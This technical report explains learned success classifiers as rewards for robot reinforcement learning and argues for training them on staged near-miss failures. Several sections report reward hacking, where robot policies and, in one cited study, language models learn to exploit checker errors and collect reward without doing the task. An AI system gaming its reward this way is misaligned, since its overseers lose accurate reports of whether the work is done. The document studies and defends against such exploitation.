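# Hard negatives and near-miss states in learned robot success classifiers

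## What is a learned success classifier, and what is a near-miss?

A learned success classifier is a neural network that takes an observation from a robot, usually a camera image, and outputs the probability that the robot's task is done. Engineers use these networks to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves at a task by trial and error. A near-miss is a failed state that differs from success in one or a few features that matter, such as a connector seated halfway or a mug resting on the rim of its coaster. A classifier can easily mistake a near-miss for a success, and a robot that learns from the classifier's output may then learn to reach the near-miss instead of completing the task. Researchers therefore gather near-misses and train the classifier on them as examples of failure.

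### Why a reward is hard to program from images

At each time step the robot receives an observation, typically one or more camera images together with the position of its gripper, and carries out an action, such as moving the gripper a few millimetres. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, and a rollout is one attempt at the task by a policy, from start to end. A reward function attaches a number to each step. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, which describes an open-source package for training robots, write the goal of learning in the standard way: find the policy that maximises the expected value of

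Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ the action, r the reward, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Unless someone also demonstrates the task, the reward is the only thing that tells the algorithm what the task is.

In a simulator, a program can check whether a mug is on a coaster by reading their coordinates. A real robot has only pixels, so a programmer who wants to reward "mug on coaster" must first build a vision system that finds both objects. Some tasks avoid this step. Luo, Hu and colleagues could write the reward for inserting a circuit board by hand, because the gripper holds the board rigidly and the board's position can be worked out from the gripper's. More often, engineers have added sensors. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists a thermal camera or a scale to judge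 pouring, motion capture to follow a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle. Each of these serves one task and has to stay in place wherever the robot practises.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to drape a cloth over a box. For comparison, they trained one policy on a reward that measured only the gripper's distance from its final position. That policy moved the gripper to the right place in a straight line but left the cloth undraped. A person could have seen the failure at a glance, but no person could label every state, because a single training run collects tens or even hundreds of thousands of them. People can easily tell whether an outcome is a success, but they find it hard to write a program that does the same. A success classifier learns from their judgments and takes the place of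 that program.

### How the classifier learns

*Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations* (2021) defines the classifier as a function f that maps an image, or a short sequence of images, to a probability of success between 0 and 1, written p(success | image), or p for short. Each training image has a label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Images labelled 1 are called goal images and show the finished task, while images labelled 0 are called negatives. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) stress in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that goal images are easier for a person to provide than full demonstrations, because the person shows what the outcome should look like and need not know how to reach it.

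The training datasets can be small. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically train the success classifier for their HIL-SERL system on 200 positive and 1,000 negative images per task (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*).

Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ].

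For a goal image, only the first term is nonzero and the loss falls as p rises towards 1, while for a negative, only the second is nonzero and the loss falls as p drops towards 0. A negative that the network scores at 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the loss, but one scored at 0.9 adds 2.3, some 230 times as much. Failures that look like success therefore affect the network's weights most, provided they are in the training set.

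The output p is a probability only relative to the training set. If an image resembles some of the training images, a network that minimises the loss perfectly would output the share of positives among them. The loss does not determine the output for an image unlike any in the training set, so the network may output 0.02 or 0.98.

### From a probability to a reward

One of the two usual ways to turn p into a reward is to give the policy log p at every step. This reward is never positive. It is close to 0 when the classifier is confident of success, −0.7 at p = 0.5 and −4.6 at p = 0.01. Fu and colleagues derive this form by treating success as an event that occurs with probability p at each step. Summing the logarithms over a rollout gives the logarithm of the product, which corresponds to the event happening at every step, so the best policy reaches success early and stays there. They show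 that the algorithm needs a different update rule if success need only happen once. In practice, log p is useful because it often rises gradually as the robot nears the goal, which gives the policy a signal to follow. But a neural network's output can jump from near 0 to near 1 over a tiny change in the image, so Singh and colleagues smoothed their classifier by also training it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

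The other way is to apply a threshold, so that the reward is 1 when p exceeds some value and 0 otherwise. *PAKT* (2026), which reports insertion tasks on a robot arm, sets the threshold at 0.85. Such a reward doesn't guide the robot on the way to the goal, so the HIL-SERL team used human demonstrations and corrections during training. They preferred this because gradual rewards take time to design and must be redesigned for each task.

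A classifier with a threshold can make two kinds of error: a false positive, where it accepts a failed state as success, and a false negative, where it rejects a successful state. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Xie and colleagues chose to do this because their networks' probabilities were not always reliable. They gave no reward when p was below the threshold and a reward of p when it was above. *VLAW* (2026) applies a threshold to a video-and-language model that judges whole rollouts, counting a rollout as a success only if the model gives the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8. In a check on 40 hand-labelled rollouts, this produced far fewer false positives than the model's plain yes or no. However, a higher threshold removes only the false positives that the network is unsure about, so a failed state scored at 0.99 still passes any threshold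 in practical use.

### What goal images leave open

Suppose a person takes 80 photographs of a mug on a coaster in one afternoon, under one light. Singh and colleagues used the same number of success images for a task of this kind. In every picture the arm has just let go of the mug, so its pose is much the same, and the coaster hasn't moved, so the mug is always in the same part of the frame. The negatives, taken that same afternoon, show the arm at rest and the mug elsewhere on the table. "Mug on coaster" separates the two sets perfectly, but so do "arm stretched out" and "mug in this part of the frame". All three rules give the same cross-entropy loss, and nothing in the data favours the one the person intended. The difference appears only when somebody later moves the coaster ten centimetres and the robot pushes the mug to the old spot.

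Which features matter depends on the task. Xie and colleagues note that when a robot arranges objects, their relative positions matter but the robot's pose does not. When it puts an object into a container, it matters whether the object is inside, but not where the container stands. A classifier can also learn a rule that is too narrow. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. No single image defines that goal, so their example images showed successful placements in different slots. A network trained on examples of only one slot could well have learned to reject the others.

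*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) gives experimental evidence that networks pick up the wrong features. The experiments were run in simulation with a discriminator, which is closely related to a success classifier. The discriminator learns to tell an expert's images from those of the robot in training, and the robot earns reward for images the discriminator classifies as the expert's. When the expert's gripper was a different shade from the learner's, the baseline method got worse at lifting a block, even though the researchers had randomly altered the training images to discourage such shortcuts. In another test, a standard agent that could lift the block failed when two irrelevant blocks were on the table. Żołna and colleagues argue that generic fixes such as randomly altering images cannot solve the problem in general, because the missing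 information is not in the images and somebody has to add it.

The setting in these experiments is harsher than that of an ordinary success classifier. As the robot improves, its images come to match the expert's in every relevant way, leaving the discriminator only irrelevant differences to use. This does not happen to a classifier trained on a fixed set of failures. The experiments show that the mechanism is real, but they provide little evidence of how often it spoils a classifier trained on well-chosen negatives.

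### Negatives, hard negatives and near-misses

A negative is any training example labelled unsuccessful. An easy negative is one that the current classifier already scores low, such as a mug at the far end of the table or a memory card held well above its slot. A hard negative is one that the current classifier scores as a likely success, or nearly so.

The term "hard negative" comes from computer vision. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces hard negative mining to Sung and Poggio's work on face detection in the mid-1990s. Researchers train a detector on all the face images and a small random set of background patches, find other background patches that it mistakes for faces, add those to the training set and train again. A patch that is hard in the first round may well be easy in the second, because the detector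 has been retrained.

The term "near-miss" is older than "hard negative" and describes the state itself. According to *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, Winston introduced it in 1970 for a negative example very similar to a positive one, ideally with a single difference. This similarity made it easier for a learning program to find the conditions for belonging to a category. For a robot, the difference must matter to the task. A mug with a third of its base over the edge of the coaster is a near-miss, and so is a memory card seated at one end and raised at the other. A card in the neighbouring slot is also a near-miss, even if it changes many pixels in the image.

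Near-misses are often hard negatives, but not always. If a side camera shows the gap under a half-seated card, the classifier may reject it easily. Some hard negatives are also not near-misses. For example, a classifier that has learned to rely on the arm's pose will accept an image of the arm in its usual final position with the mug on the floor. The table shows some cases for the memory card, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.85.

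| State of the card | Near-miss? | p | Reward as log p | Reward by threshold | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully seated in the right slot | no, a success | 0.97 | −0.03 | 1 | correctly accepted |
| Fully seated, under unusual light | no, a success | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0 | false negative |
| Seated at one end, raised at the other | yes | 0.93 | −0.07 | 1 | hard negative, false positive |
| Pushed in halfway | yes | 0.75 | −0.29 | 0 | hard negative |
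| In the neighbouring slot | yes | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0 | easy negative |
| On the table, with glare hiding the slot | no | 0.90 | −0.11 | 1 | hard negative, false positive |
| Held ten centimetres above the board | no | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 | easy negative |

The form of the reward matters a lot for the card seated only halfway. It earns nothing under the threshold, but under log p it earns almost as much as the finished task and much more than a properly seated card in bad light.

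Researchers do not always distinguish hard negatives from near-misses. *PAKT* uses "hard negatives" for incomplete insertion, asymmetric seating and contact at the wrong slot, all recorded before there was a classifier to test them on. This report calls these near-misses, which the researchers expected to be hard for a classifier.

Failures of any kind are harder to collect than goal images. Xie and colleagues say that providing them is time-consuming and counter-intuitive for ordinary users. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that public robot datasets contain few failures, because researchers who train robots by imitation keep the expert demonstrations and filter out the rest. So most projects have to make or find their own negatives. A person can stage them by steering the robot into failed states, as in the memory-card work. Negatives can also come from the policy's own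 attempts. Fu and colleagues use every state the policy visits as a negative, with no human check, while Singh and colleagues have an algorithm pick a few dozen of the visited states and ask a person to label each one. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, create synthetic negatives from videos of successful rollouts, either by pairing them with an instruction that the robot did not carry out or by cutting them off before the task is done.

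## How does a policy exploit the classifier's mistakes?

A success classifier can score all its training images correctly and still give a robot the wrong reward. A policy in training soon produces images unlike any in the training set, and the classifier gives some of them a high score by accident. Reinforcement learning then makes the actions that led to those images more likely.

### How the failure develops

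Suppose a robot must push a mug onto a coaster and begins with nearly random actions. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 10 end with the mug on the coaster, and the classifier accepts all 10. It also accepts 1% of the 990 failures, or about 10 false positives. The classifier judges 99% of the rollouts correctly, but about half of the rollouts that earn a reward are failures.

The next update raises the probability of the actions that preceded a reward, whether the reward came from a real success or a false positive. What the policy learns then depends largely on which of the two is easier to repeat. Pushing a mug onto a coaster takes a precise series of contacts, while a false positive may require only that the arm swing to one side of the camera's view, which works wherever the mug stands. The policy then reaches the false positive more often and collects more reward there, so the following update makes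 that behavior more likely still. Real successes become rarer, so the policy gets less of the reward that could have led it back to the task. The classifier's accuracy collapses on the images the robot now produces, but stays the same on its original test images because those don't change.

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a blog post about the cloth-draping and bookshelf project, includes a video of a policy exploiting the classifier. The robot must push a green object onto a red marker, and the classifier's output is the reward. In the video, the arm has moved into an odd pose and the object is not on the marker, but the classifier outputs a success probability of 1.0. The classifier's negatives included nothing like this pose. This state earns the maximum reward, with or without a threshold, so the policy could gain nothing more by doing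 the task.

Singh concludes that a fixed set of negatives would have to cover every part of the space the robot can visit. That is hard because a person must think of the odd poses in advance. A single video can't show how common the problem is, but policies that learned from fixed classifiers had a 0% success rate on all three of the project's real-robot tasks.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no answers from a general vision-language model, which reads images and text and produces text, to reward a simulated arm for fitting a nut onto a peg. Over five runs, the reward climbed during training while true success stayed at zero. The model often answered "yes" when the arm had only picked up the nut. This false positive lies on the way to the goal, so a policy reaches it early, and the reward then gives it no incentive to go further.

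Policies do not always exploit the classifier's mistakes. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards (2023)*, agents that learned only from a vision-language reward also earned more of the true reward, and the researchers saw no exploitation within their training budget. The budget matters because a policy has to come across a high-scoring failure before it can repeat it, and longer training gives it more chances to do so.

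### Why a low error rate per frame gives little protection

A classifier usually judges many frames in each rollout. Take a false-positive rate of 1% per frame and a failed rollout of 100 frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If a classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each frame of a failed 100-frame rollout, and its errors are independent, a system that ends the rollout and gives the reward at the first accepted frame would reward 63% of failures. Requiring two accepted frames in a row would reduce this to about 1%, because each of the 99 pairs of neighbouring frames has a 0.01 × 0.01 chance of being wrong twice (99 × 0.0001 ≈ 1%).

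Real errors are not independent, though, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and a network gives similar outputs for similar images. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies (2026)*, a study of robots that use a success detector to decide when to move on to the next instruction, warns that a real detector's errors may be highly correlated from one state to the next. If the overall rate is still 1% but each false positive has a 90% chance of persisting into the next frame, the errors come in runs of ten frames on average. Only about 10% of failed rollouts then contain a run, but the two-frame rule lowers that figure only to about 9%.

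Even this calculation assumes that the policy encounters the errors by chance. The 1% is an average over frames from one policy, and training changes the policy. Once it learns to hold the arm in a pose the classifier wrongly accepts, nearly every frame is a false positive. Requiring two or even twenty positive frames in a row doesn't prevent this, because the policy can meet the requirement by keeping the arm still.

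Whether a policy learns to exploit an error depends on whether it can reach the error and how reliably the error is rewarded. Researchers have tested this most directly on language models. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also rewarded any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the models learned to write program code followed by made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. When it was "Certainly", they began with the word and mostly still did the arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off below normal. The outcome depended on how often the word appeared before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be right. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, that the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only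 half the time.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the harm it did. In another of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. Accepting them on only one side of the correct value did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start.

A robot policy can exploit an odd pose that the classifier scores highly more easily than sunlight that raises the score for a few minutes each afternoon, because the arm can adopt the pose in every rollout, while the sunlight is rare and outside its control. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for robot policies that predicts which failures grow under training.

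### Why false positives usually do more harm than false negatives

Training tends to make false positives more common and false negatives rarer. A false positive rewards the policy for reaching a state where the task is unfinished, which can steer the policy toward that state. If the classifier instead rejects a finished task under unusual light, the policy gets no reward there but still gets it for the same result under normal light. The policy then learns more slowly and may end up with a narrower skill.

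In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) compared the effects of false positives and false negatives on a task where a robot arm had to move its gripper to a target point. They started with a correct reward and randomly changed some failures to successes in one condition, and some successes to failures in the other. The arm learned the task even with a very large rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives increased.

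Part of that gap arises because failed steps far outnumber successful ones. If an untrained policy is at the target in 20 of 1,000 steps, a 10% false-positive rate adds 98 false rewards, while a 10% false-negative rate removes only 2 true ones. The policy also couldn't exploit these errors, because they were random. With 10% false positives, a failed state receives an average reward of 0.1 and a success receives 1, so doing the task remains the best policy. The damage came from noise alone, and errors that recur at a particular pose should do more.

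Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, reach the same conclusion by a different method. They prove that false positives raise an upper limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, and that false negatives do not change it. A higher limit permits worse results but doesn't guarantee them, so they also ran experiments in game environments with artificially corrupted rewards. False positives reduced final scores more than false negatives did.

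More recent evidence comes from *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, which describes a simulated two-armed robot in which one model issues short commands and another carries them out. The researchers corrupted the success detector at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, performance rose slightly. At higher rates, false positives reduced performance drastically, probably because the robot moved on without completing the command, while false negatives reduced it moderately. No policy was learning from the detector, so this damage doesn't include any that exploitation would add. The test probably understates the harm from false negatives, because the corruption was independent from state to state. A missed success soon had another chance to be detected, whereas a real detector may keep missing it.

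*Robometer (2026)* reports counts from training a policy on a real arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The researchers improved a pretrained policy with either their own reward model, also called Robometer, or RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues trained partly on synthetic negatives.

| Reward model | True positives in training | False positives in training | Success before | Success after |
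|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 20% | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 20% | 85% |

Many of RoboReward's false positives were rollouts in which the robot handled the wrong object. The policy still improved, even though 45 of the 51 rewards for success were false. Training with RoboReward worked less well on a longer task, in which the robot had to put a corn cob into a pot and then put on the lid. The pretrained policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the maximum score. Training did not raise the success rate above the initial 20%, and the resulting policy often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack. Training with Robometer raised the success rate to 70%. The two models differ in more than their false positives, and each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The corn result does fit the mechanism well, because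 the pretrained policy already reached the near-miss often, so RoboReward could reinforce that mistake from the start of training.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a classifier should simply be as strict as possible. Gumbsch and colleagues searched for a better instruction for their vision-language model by maximising

(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes accepted).

A perfect instruction scores 1.01. An instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, which is higher than the 0.99 for one that accepts every success and only 2% of failures. The search rarely recovered once it had found an instruction that always produced "no", so the researchers ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result. Strictness helps only if the classifier still accepts some successes that the early policy can reach.

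### Perceived and true success in SOLE-R1

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares exploitation with the opposite problem, a reward too weak to learn from. SOLE-R1 is a reward model that takes a video of the robot, briefly describes what has changed, and outputs a progress score between −100 and 100. This score is clipped and scaled to produce the reward. The researchers tested the model on 40 tasks in simulation and on a real arm. Each policy started from random actions, with no demonstrations or access to the true reward. Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the reward model, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini.

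For each task, the researchers plotted perceived success against true success. Perceived success is the highest progress the reward model predicts during a rollout, averaged over rollouts. True success is calculated the same way from the true reward. High perceived success with low true success indicates exploitation, which they call reward hacking. If both are low, the policy has failed without earning much reward, which they call a "signal-limited" failure. Failures with GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER were mainly reward hacking, while most failures with SOLE-R1 were signal-limited. Perceived success depends on the highest score in each rollout, so a single stray frame can inflate it, as the 63% figure illustrates. The plot may therefore exaggerate exploitation somewhat.

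The researchers also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and gave each failure one main cause.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear from the camera view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on appearances that go with success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
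| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

With so few rollouts, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap in reported successes is large. The general models misclassified a gripper close to an object as a grasp, or an object hidden from view as lifted. Policies learned to produce these states.

The row on appearances covers shortcuts such as proximity and alignment, where the gripper is near the handle but hasn't pulled it, or a part is lined up with its opening but isn't inside. All four models mistakenly rewarded these near-misses at similar rates, but the size of the reward differed. SOLE-R1 usually gave them a moderate progress score rather than a full one, although even a moderate score can keep a policy hovering in such a state instead of finishing the task.

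When the camera view left it unclear whether the robot had grasped or fully inserted an object, SOLE-R1 tended to give a low score. This made exploitation harder, but it also withheld reward from states that the robot must pass through on the way to success. Some policies kept tapping or regrasping a handle without ever opening anything. A reward model that scores progress has to treat a half-inserted part as a failure if the robot stops there, but as progress if it keeps pushing.

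Schroeder and colleagues retrained the model without parts of its data to find out what made it resistant to exploitation. Removing the written reasoning mostly made the reward flatter and noisier, which produced more signal-limited failures. Removing general training in spatial reasoning increased reward hacking, as did removing the unsuccessful rollouts, which the researchers had made by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations. The model trained without those rollouts still saw videos of successes with sections played in reverse, but these did not prevent the increase. Policies earned inflated scores by hovering near the target, lining objects up without finishing the task, or hiding the failure from the camera.

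## What does a near-miss teach that an ordinary failure does not, and how do people stage one?

A policy that collects reward by holding its arm over the coaster is exploiting a feature that the classifier associates with success. One well-chosen near-miss can remove that association, while more photographs of ordinary failures may leave it unchanged.

### A calculation with two features

Reduce each image of the mug task to two features, each either 0 or 1. Feature a is 1 if the arm is over the coaster, and feature m is 1 if the mug is on it. The goal image shows the arm just letting go of the mug, so it is (a, m) = (1, 1). An easy negative, with the arm at rest and the mug elsewhere, is (0, 0). Let the classifier be a linear rule,

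score = wₐa + wₘm + b,

followed by a sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives p = 0.5.

Many rules separate these two images. The rule 2a − 1 uses only the arm and 2m − 1 uses only the mug, yet both give the goal a score of 1 and the negative a score of −1. A standard way to choose is to take the maximum-margin rule, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Finding it means finding the smallest weights, measured by wₐ² + wₘ², that give every positive a score of at least 1 and every negative a score of at most −1. For 2a − 1 and for 2m − 1 that sum is 4. Splitting the weight evenly gives the same two scores with a sum of only 2, so the maximum-margin rule is

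score = a + m − 1.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, produces the same even split if the two weights start equal. Features a and m have identical values in both images, so their weights receive identical updates.

The near-miss (1, 0), with the arm over the coaster and the mug elsewhere, scores 0 under this rule, which gives p = 0.5. With log p as the reward, going from the easy negative to the goal raises the reward by 1.0 per step, and the policy can get 0.62 of that by moving the arm without the mug.

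Now add (1, 0) to the training set as a negative. The goal must score at least 1 and the near-miss at most −1, so their scores must differ by at least 2. The two images differ only in m, which means that wₘ has to supply the whole difference and must be at least 2. Any weight on the arm would only add to the sum of squares, so the arm's weight drops to zero and the rule becomes

score = 2m − 1.

| State | (a, m) | p under a + m − 1 | p under 2m − 1 |
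|---|---|---|---|
| Arm over the coaster, mug on it | (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Arm over the coaster, mug elsewhere | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Arm withdrawn, mug on the coaster | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Arm at rest, mug elsewhere | (0, 0) | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The near-miss also corrects the score of a state absent from both training sets. The probability of success for a mug on the coaster with the arm withdrawn, which is a success, rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Adding a thousand more photographs of (0, 0) would not make these corrections, because a + m − 1 already gives them the required score. Adding a goal image with the arm withdrawn, (0, 1), would also lead to 2m − 1, because it breaks the correlation between arm and mug with a success instead of a failure. Varied successes can therefore provide some of the same correction as near-misses.

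Real images contain many features that merely accompany success, such as an open gripper, a shadow or the angle of the wrist. If there are k of these alongside the mug feature m, the maximum-margin rule gives each of the k + 1 features a weight of 2/(k + 1). A near-miss that has all k incidental features but lacks the mug then scores (k − 1)/(k + 1). For k = 9 that is 0.8, against 1 for a real success, so the classifier barely distinguishes the two. Labelling that one near-miss as a negative sets all nine incidental weights to zero.

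This works fully only if the near-miss matches a success in everything except the mug. Suppose the gripper also differs, closed in the staged image and open in the goal image. The classifier then splits the weight equally between the mug and the gripper, and an open gripper without a mug scores 0 again. Winston preferred negatives with a single difference for the same reason. Someone staging a near-miss should change the feature that matters and keep the pose, light and background as they are in a success.

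### What the calculation leaves out

A network that takes pixels as input has no ready-made feature m. The goal and the near-miss differ in hundreds of pixels, including the mug's shadow and its reflection on the table, and any of these differences could separate a single pair of images. The network needs many near-misses, in varied positions and light, before the mug's place on the coaster is the only difference common to every pair.

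Unlike a linear rule, a deep network can also make exceptions. It may in effect memorise the few dozen staged photographs and give them a low score, while still giving a high score to nearly every other image with the arm over the coaster. The training loss is then low even though the network still uses the shortcut. Near-misses give a deep network evidence against the shortcut but don't guarantee that it will stop using it.

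The two-feature example also treats success as all or nothing, but a memory card can be 4 millimetres short of its seat or half a millimetre short. If the closest staged failure is 2 millimetres short, a maximum-margin rule based on depth puts the boundary at 1 millimetre short, and a policy can earn the reward by stopping 0.9 millimetres short. The closest near-misses in the training set therefore limit how small an error the reward can detect.

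HIL-SERL, a system by Luo and colleagues, and *PAKT* both start from ResNet-10, a small image network that has already learned general visual features from a large photograph collection. Both add a two-layer network, called the head, that turns those features into a success score. *PAKT* freezes the ResNet-10, so the near-misses can only change how the head combines existing features. That is why 100 training iterations can be enough, but it also means that near-misses help little if those features hardly change when a gap opens under the card.

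### How operators record the images

In HIL-SERL, a person steers the robot arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop device with a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction, and clicks its button when the task is complete. Images marked by a click get the label 1 and all others get 0. Luo and colleagues say that the usual 200 positive and 1,000 negative frames correspond to about ten trajectories of ten seconds each and take around five minutes to collect. The classifiers are generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data, ranging from 95% to 99% by task. The task of whipping a block out of a Jenga tower has no classifier, and a person labels each outcome instead.

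In the memory-card task, the robot starts with the card in its gripper, lines it up with the slot and pushes down. An attempt counts as a success when the card is fully inserted but the locking clips are still open, so the card is easy to pull out for another attempt. A little too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it not fully inserted. Both are near-misses because the gripper ends up almost where it would after a success. The classifier receives images from two wrist cameras, cropped to the relevant area and reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and its accuracy is 97%.

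Ordinary recordings already include some near-misses, because a card passes through every depth on its way into the slot, but these frames are few and similar. If the final push lasts half a second and the cameras record ten frames a second, ten trajectories yield about 50 frames of partial insertion among 1,000 negatives. In all of them the card is upright and in the right slot, because a competent operator is inserting it. A classifier could wrongly accept 36 of these frames, classify everything else correctly and still be 97% accurate on the 1,200 images.

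For some tasks, Luo and colleagues therefore recorded extra examples of false positives and false negatives. They show a few for the memory card but don't say how many they used. The examples cover errors the classifier has already made and errors it seems likely to make. In the two-feature calculation, the extra negatives correspond to (1, 0) and the extra positives to (0, 1).

*PAKT* follows the same recipe but makes near-misses part of the plan for every task. Its four tasks are inserting a peg, a memory card, and two parts of a data-centre computer tray: a fixture and a busbar, which is a metal bar that carries power. Before any policy training, the operator records short rollouts and holds down a button for as long as the task is in a finished state. Each task has its own classifier, because a seated peg and a seated busbar look quite different. The operator deliberately brings the part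 into states that resemble success, and each kind of state rules out a different shortcut:

- With incomplete insertion, the card is upright and in the right slot but not deep enough. A rule based on the position of the card over the slot fails here.
- With asymmetric seating, one end of the card is at full depth and the other is raised. A rule that depends on the appearance of one end fails.
- With contact at the wrong slot, the card and gripper can look much as they do at the right one. Wrist cameras move with the gripper, so the card also stays in about the same part of the image, and the classifier has to use the surrounding parts of the board.

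| | HIL-SERL | PAKT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive frames per task | about 200 | about 1,500 |
| Negative frames per task | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Near-misses | extra examples for some tasks | planned for every task |
| How the operator marks success | clicks a button | holds a button down |
| Training iterations | 100 | 100 |
| What the comparison experiments vary | demonstrations and human corrections | robot controller and teaching device |

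At ten frames a second, the 4,500 images for one *PAKT* task would take seven and a half minutes to record. Deciding which failures to stage and putting the robot into them is harder.

Labelling with a button is fast, but its errors fall on the frames where they do the most damage. An operator who presses 0.3 seconds late mislabels three frames of a fully seated card as failures in each rollout. One who presses early labels the last moments of insertion as success, which teaches the classifier to accept the near-miss that staging is meant to teach it to reject. Late presses also do harm when the reward threshold is high. If 15% of the frames showing a seated card are labelled 0, the output that minimises the loss on those frames is 0.85. *PAKT* gives a reward only above 0.85, so a classifier with that output would reject every finished insertion. Pausing before and after each press, and discarding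 the frames in between, would avoid most of these errors.

Once the classifier is trained, *PAKT* freezes all of it and uses it only to calculate the reward. The same image therefore gets the same reward in the first rollout and the last, but the policy can exploit any remaining false positives throughout its own training.

### Evidence that near-misses help

HIL-SERL's memory-card policy succeeded in all 100 test trials after an hour and a half of training, and *PAKT* reports an average success rate of 98% over five training runs. A policy that had learned to stop at a half-seated card could not have reached these figures. However, neither project trained a second classifier without the near-misses to see whether the policy would exploit it.

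The comparisons they did make tested other parts of the system. Luo and colleagues removed the demonstrations and the human corrections. In *PAKT*, a reproduced HIL-SERL baseline reached 88% on the memory card, while a version with the new controller and the old SpaceMouse reached 99%. The improvement therefore came from the controller and is not evidence about the classifier. *PAKT* states that hard negatives reduce false positives during training and make the reward considerably more reliable, but it gives no figures. For now, the only evidence that staging near-misses helps these systems is the researchers' own account of their experience.

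That account is plausible, but human guidance could also explain the good results. Both systems begin with about 20 demonstrations, and a person takes over when the robot makes a mistake. Half of each training batch comes from these demonstrations and corrections. This keeps the policy close to the route a person would take, where it meets few unfamiliar states and has fewer chances to find false positives. When Luo and colleagues kept the demonstrations but left out the corrections, success on the memory card fell from 100% to 48%, even though that version had ten times as many demonstrations. Corrections clearly matter a great deal, and we can't tell how much the near-misses add without a further experiment.

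To isolate the effect of near-misses, researchers would have to train two classifiers on the same positives and the same number of negatives, including staged near-misses for one and only ordinary failures for the other. They would then train a policy with each classifier and compare the policies' true success rates. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with a robot success classifier.

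In the closest test, Schroeder and colleagues removed the unsuccessful rollouts from SOLE-R1's training data, and reward hacking increased. They kept the underlying model, training procedure and computing budget the same, so this is good evidence that a reward model needs real failures in its training data. It is weaker evidence that the model needs near-misses in particular. The researchers call the removed rollouts hard negatives, but they had not selected the ones that looked most like success. They also did not replace the removed rollouts with easier failures, so the test only compares training with real failures to training without them.

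In a similar comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a RoboReward model with and without the synthetic negatives. Its average error on their benchmark was 1.45 without them and 0.845 with them. The two versions were nearly equal on the part of the benchmark that resembled the real failures still in the training set. The negatives therefore helped mainly with robots and scenes for which the model had no other failures to learn from. The benchmark consists of recorded videos, so it measures the model's accuracy, not how a policy behaves when it trains on the scores.

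Outside robotics, the evidence on hard negatives is mixed. *Aligning by Misaligning* (2025) reports a favourable result for a model that matches images with captions. The researchers collected the 5, 10 or 20 most similar candidates for each example as possible negatives, then trained the model with a progressively tighter tolerance for ambiguity. From the loosest setting to the tightest, the share of wrong captions that the model ranked above the right one fell by about 75%. The model also found the right caption more often, so it had not just become stricter.

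*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) compares hard negatives with random ones, a control that the robot studies lack. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish targets from clutter in sonar images, then trained it further on all the known targets and the 5,000 pieces of clutter it had scored as most like a target. In an otherwise identical run, they drew the 5,000 pieces at random. Over three repetitions, the number of false alarms differed by −12 ± 139, which is indistinguishable from zero. The only measure with a clear difference slightly favoured the random selection.

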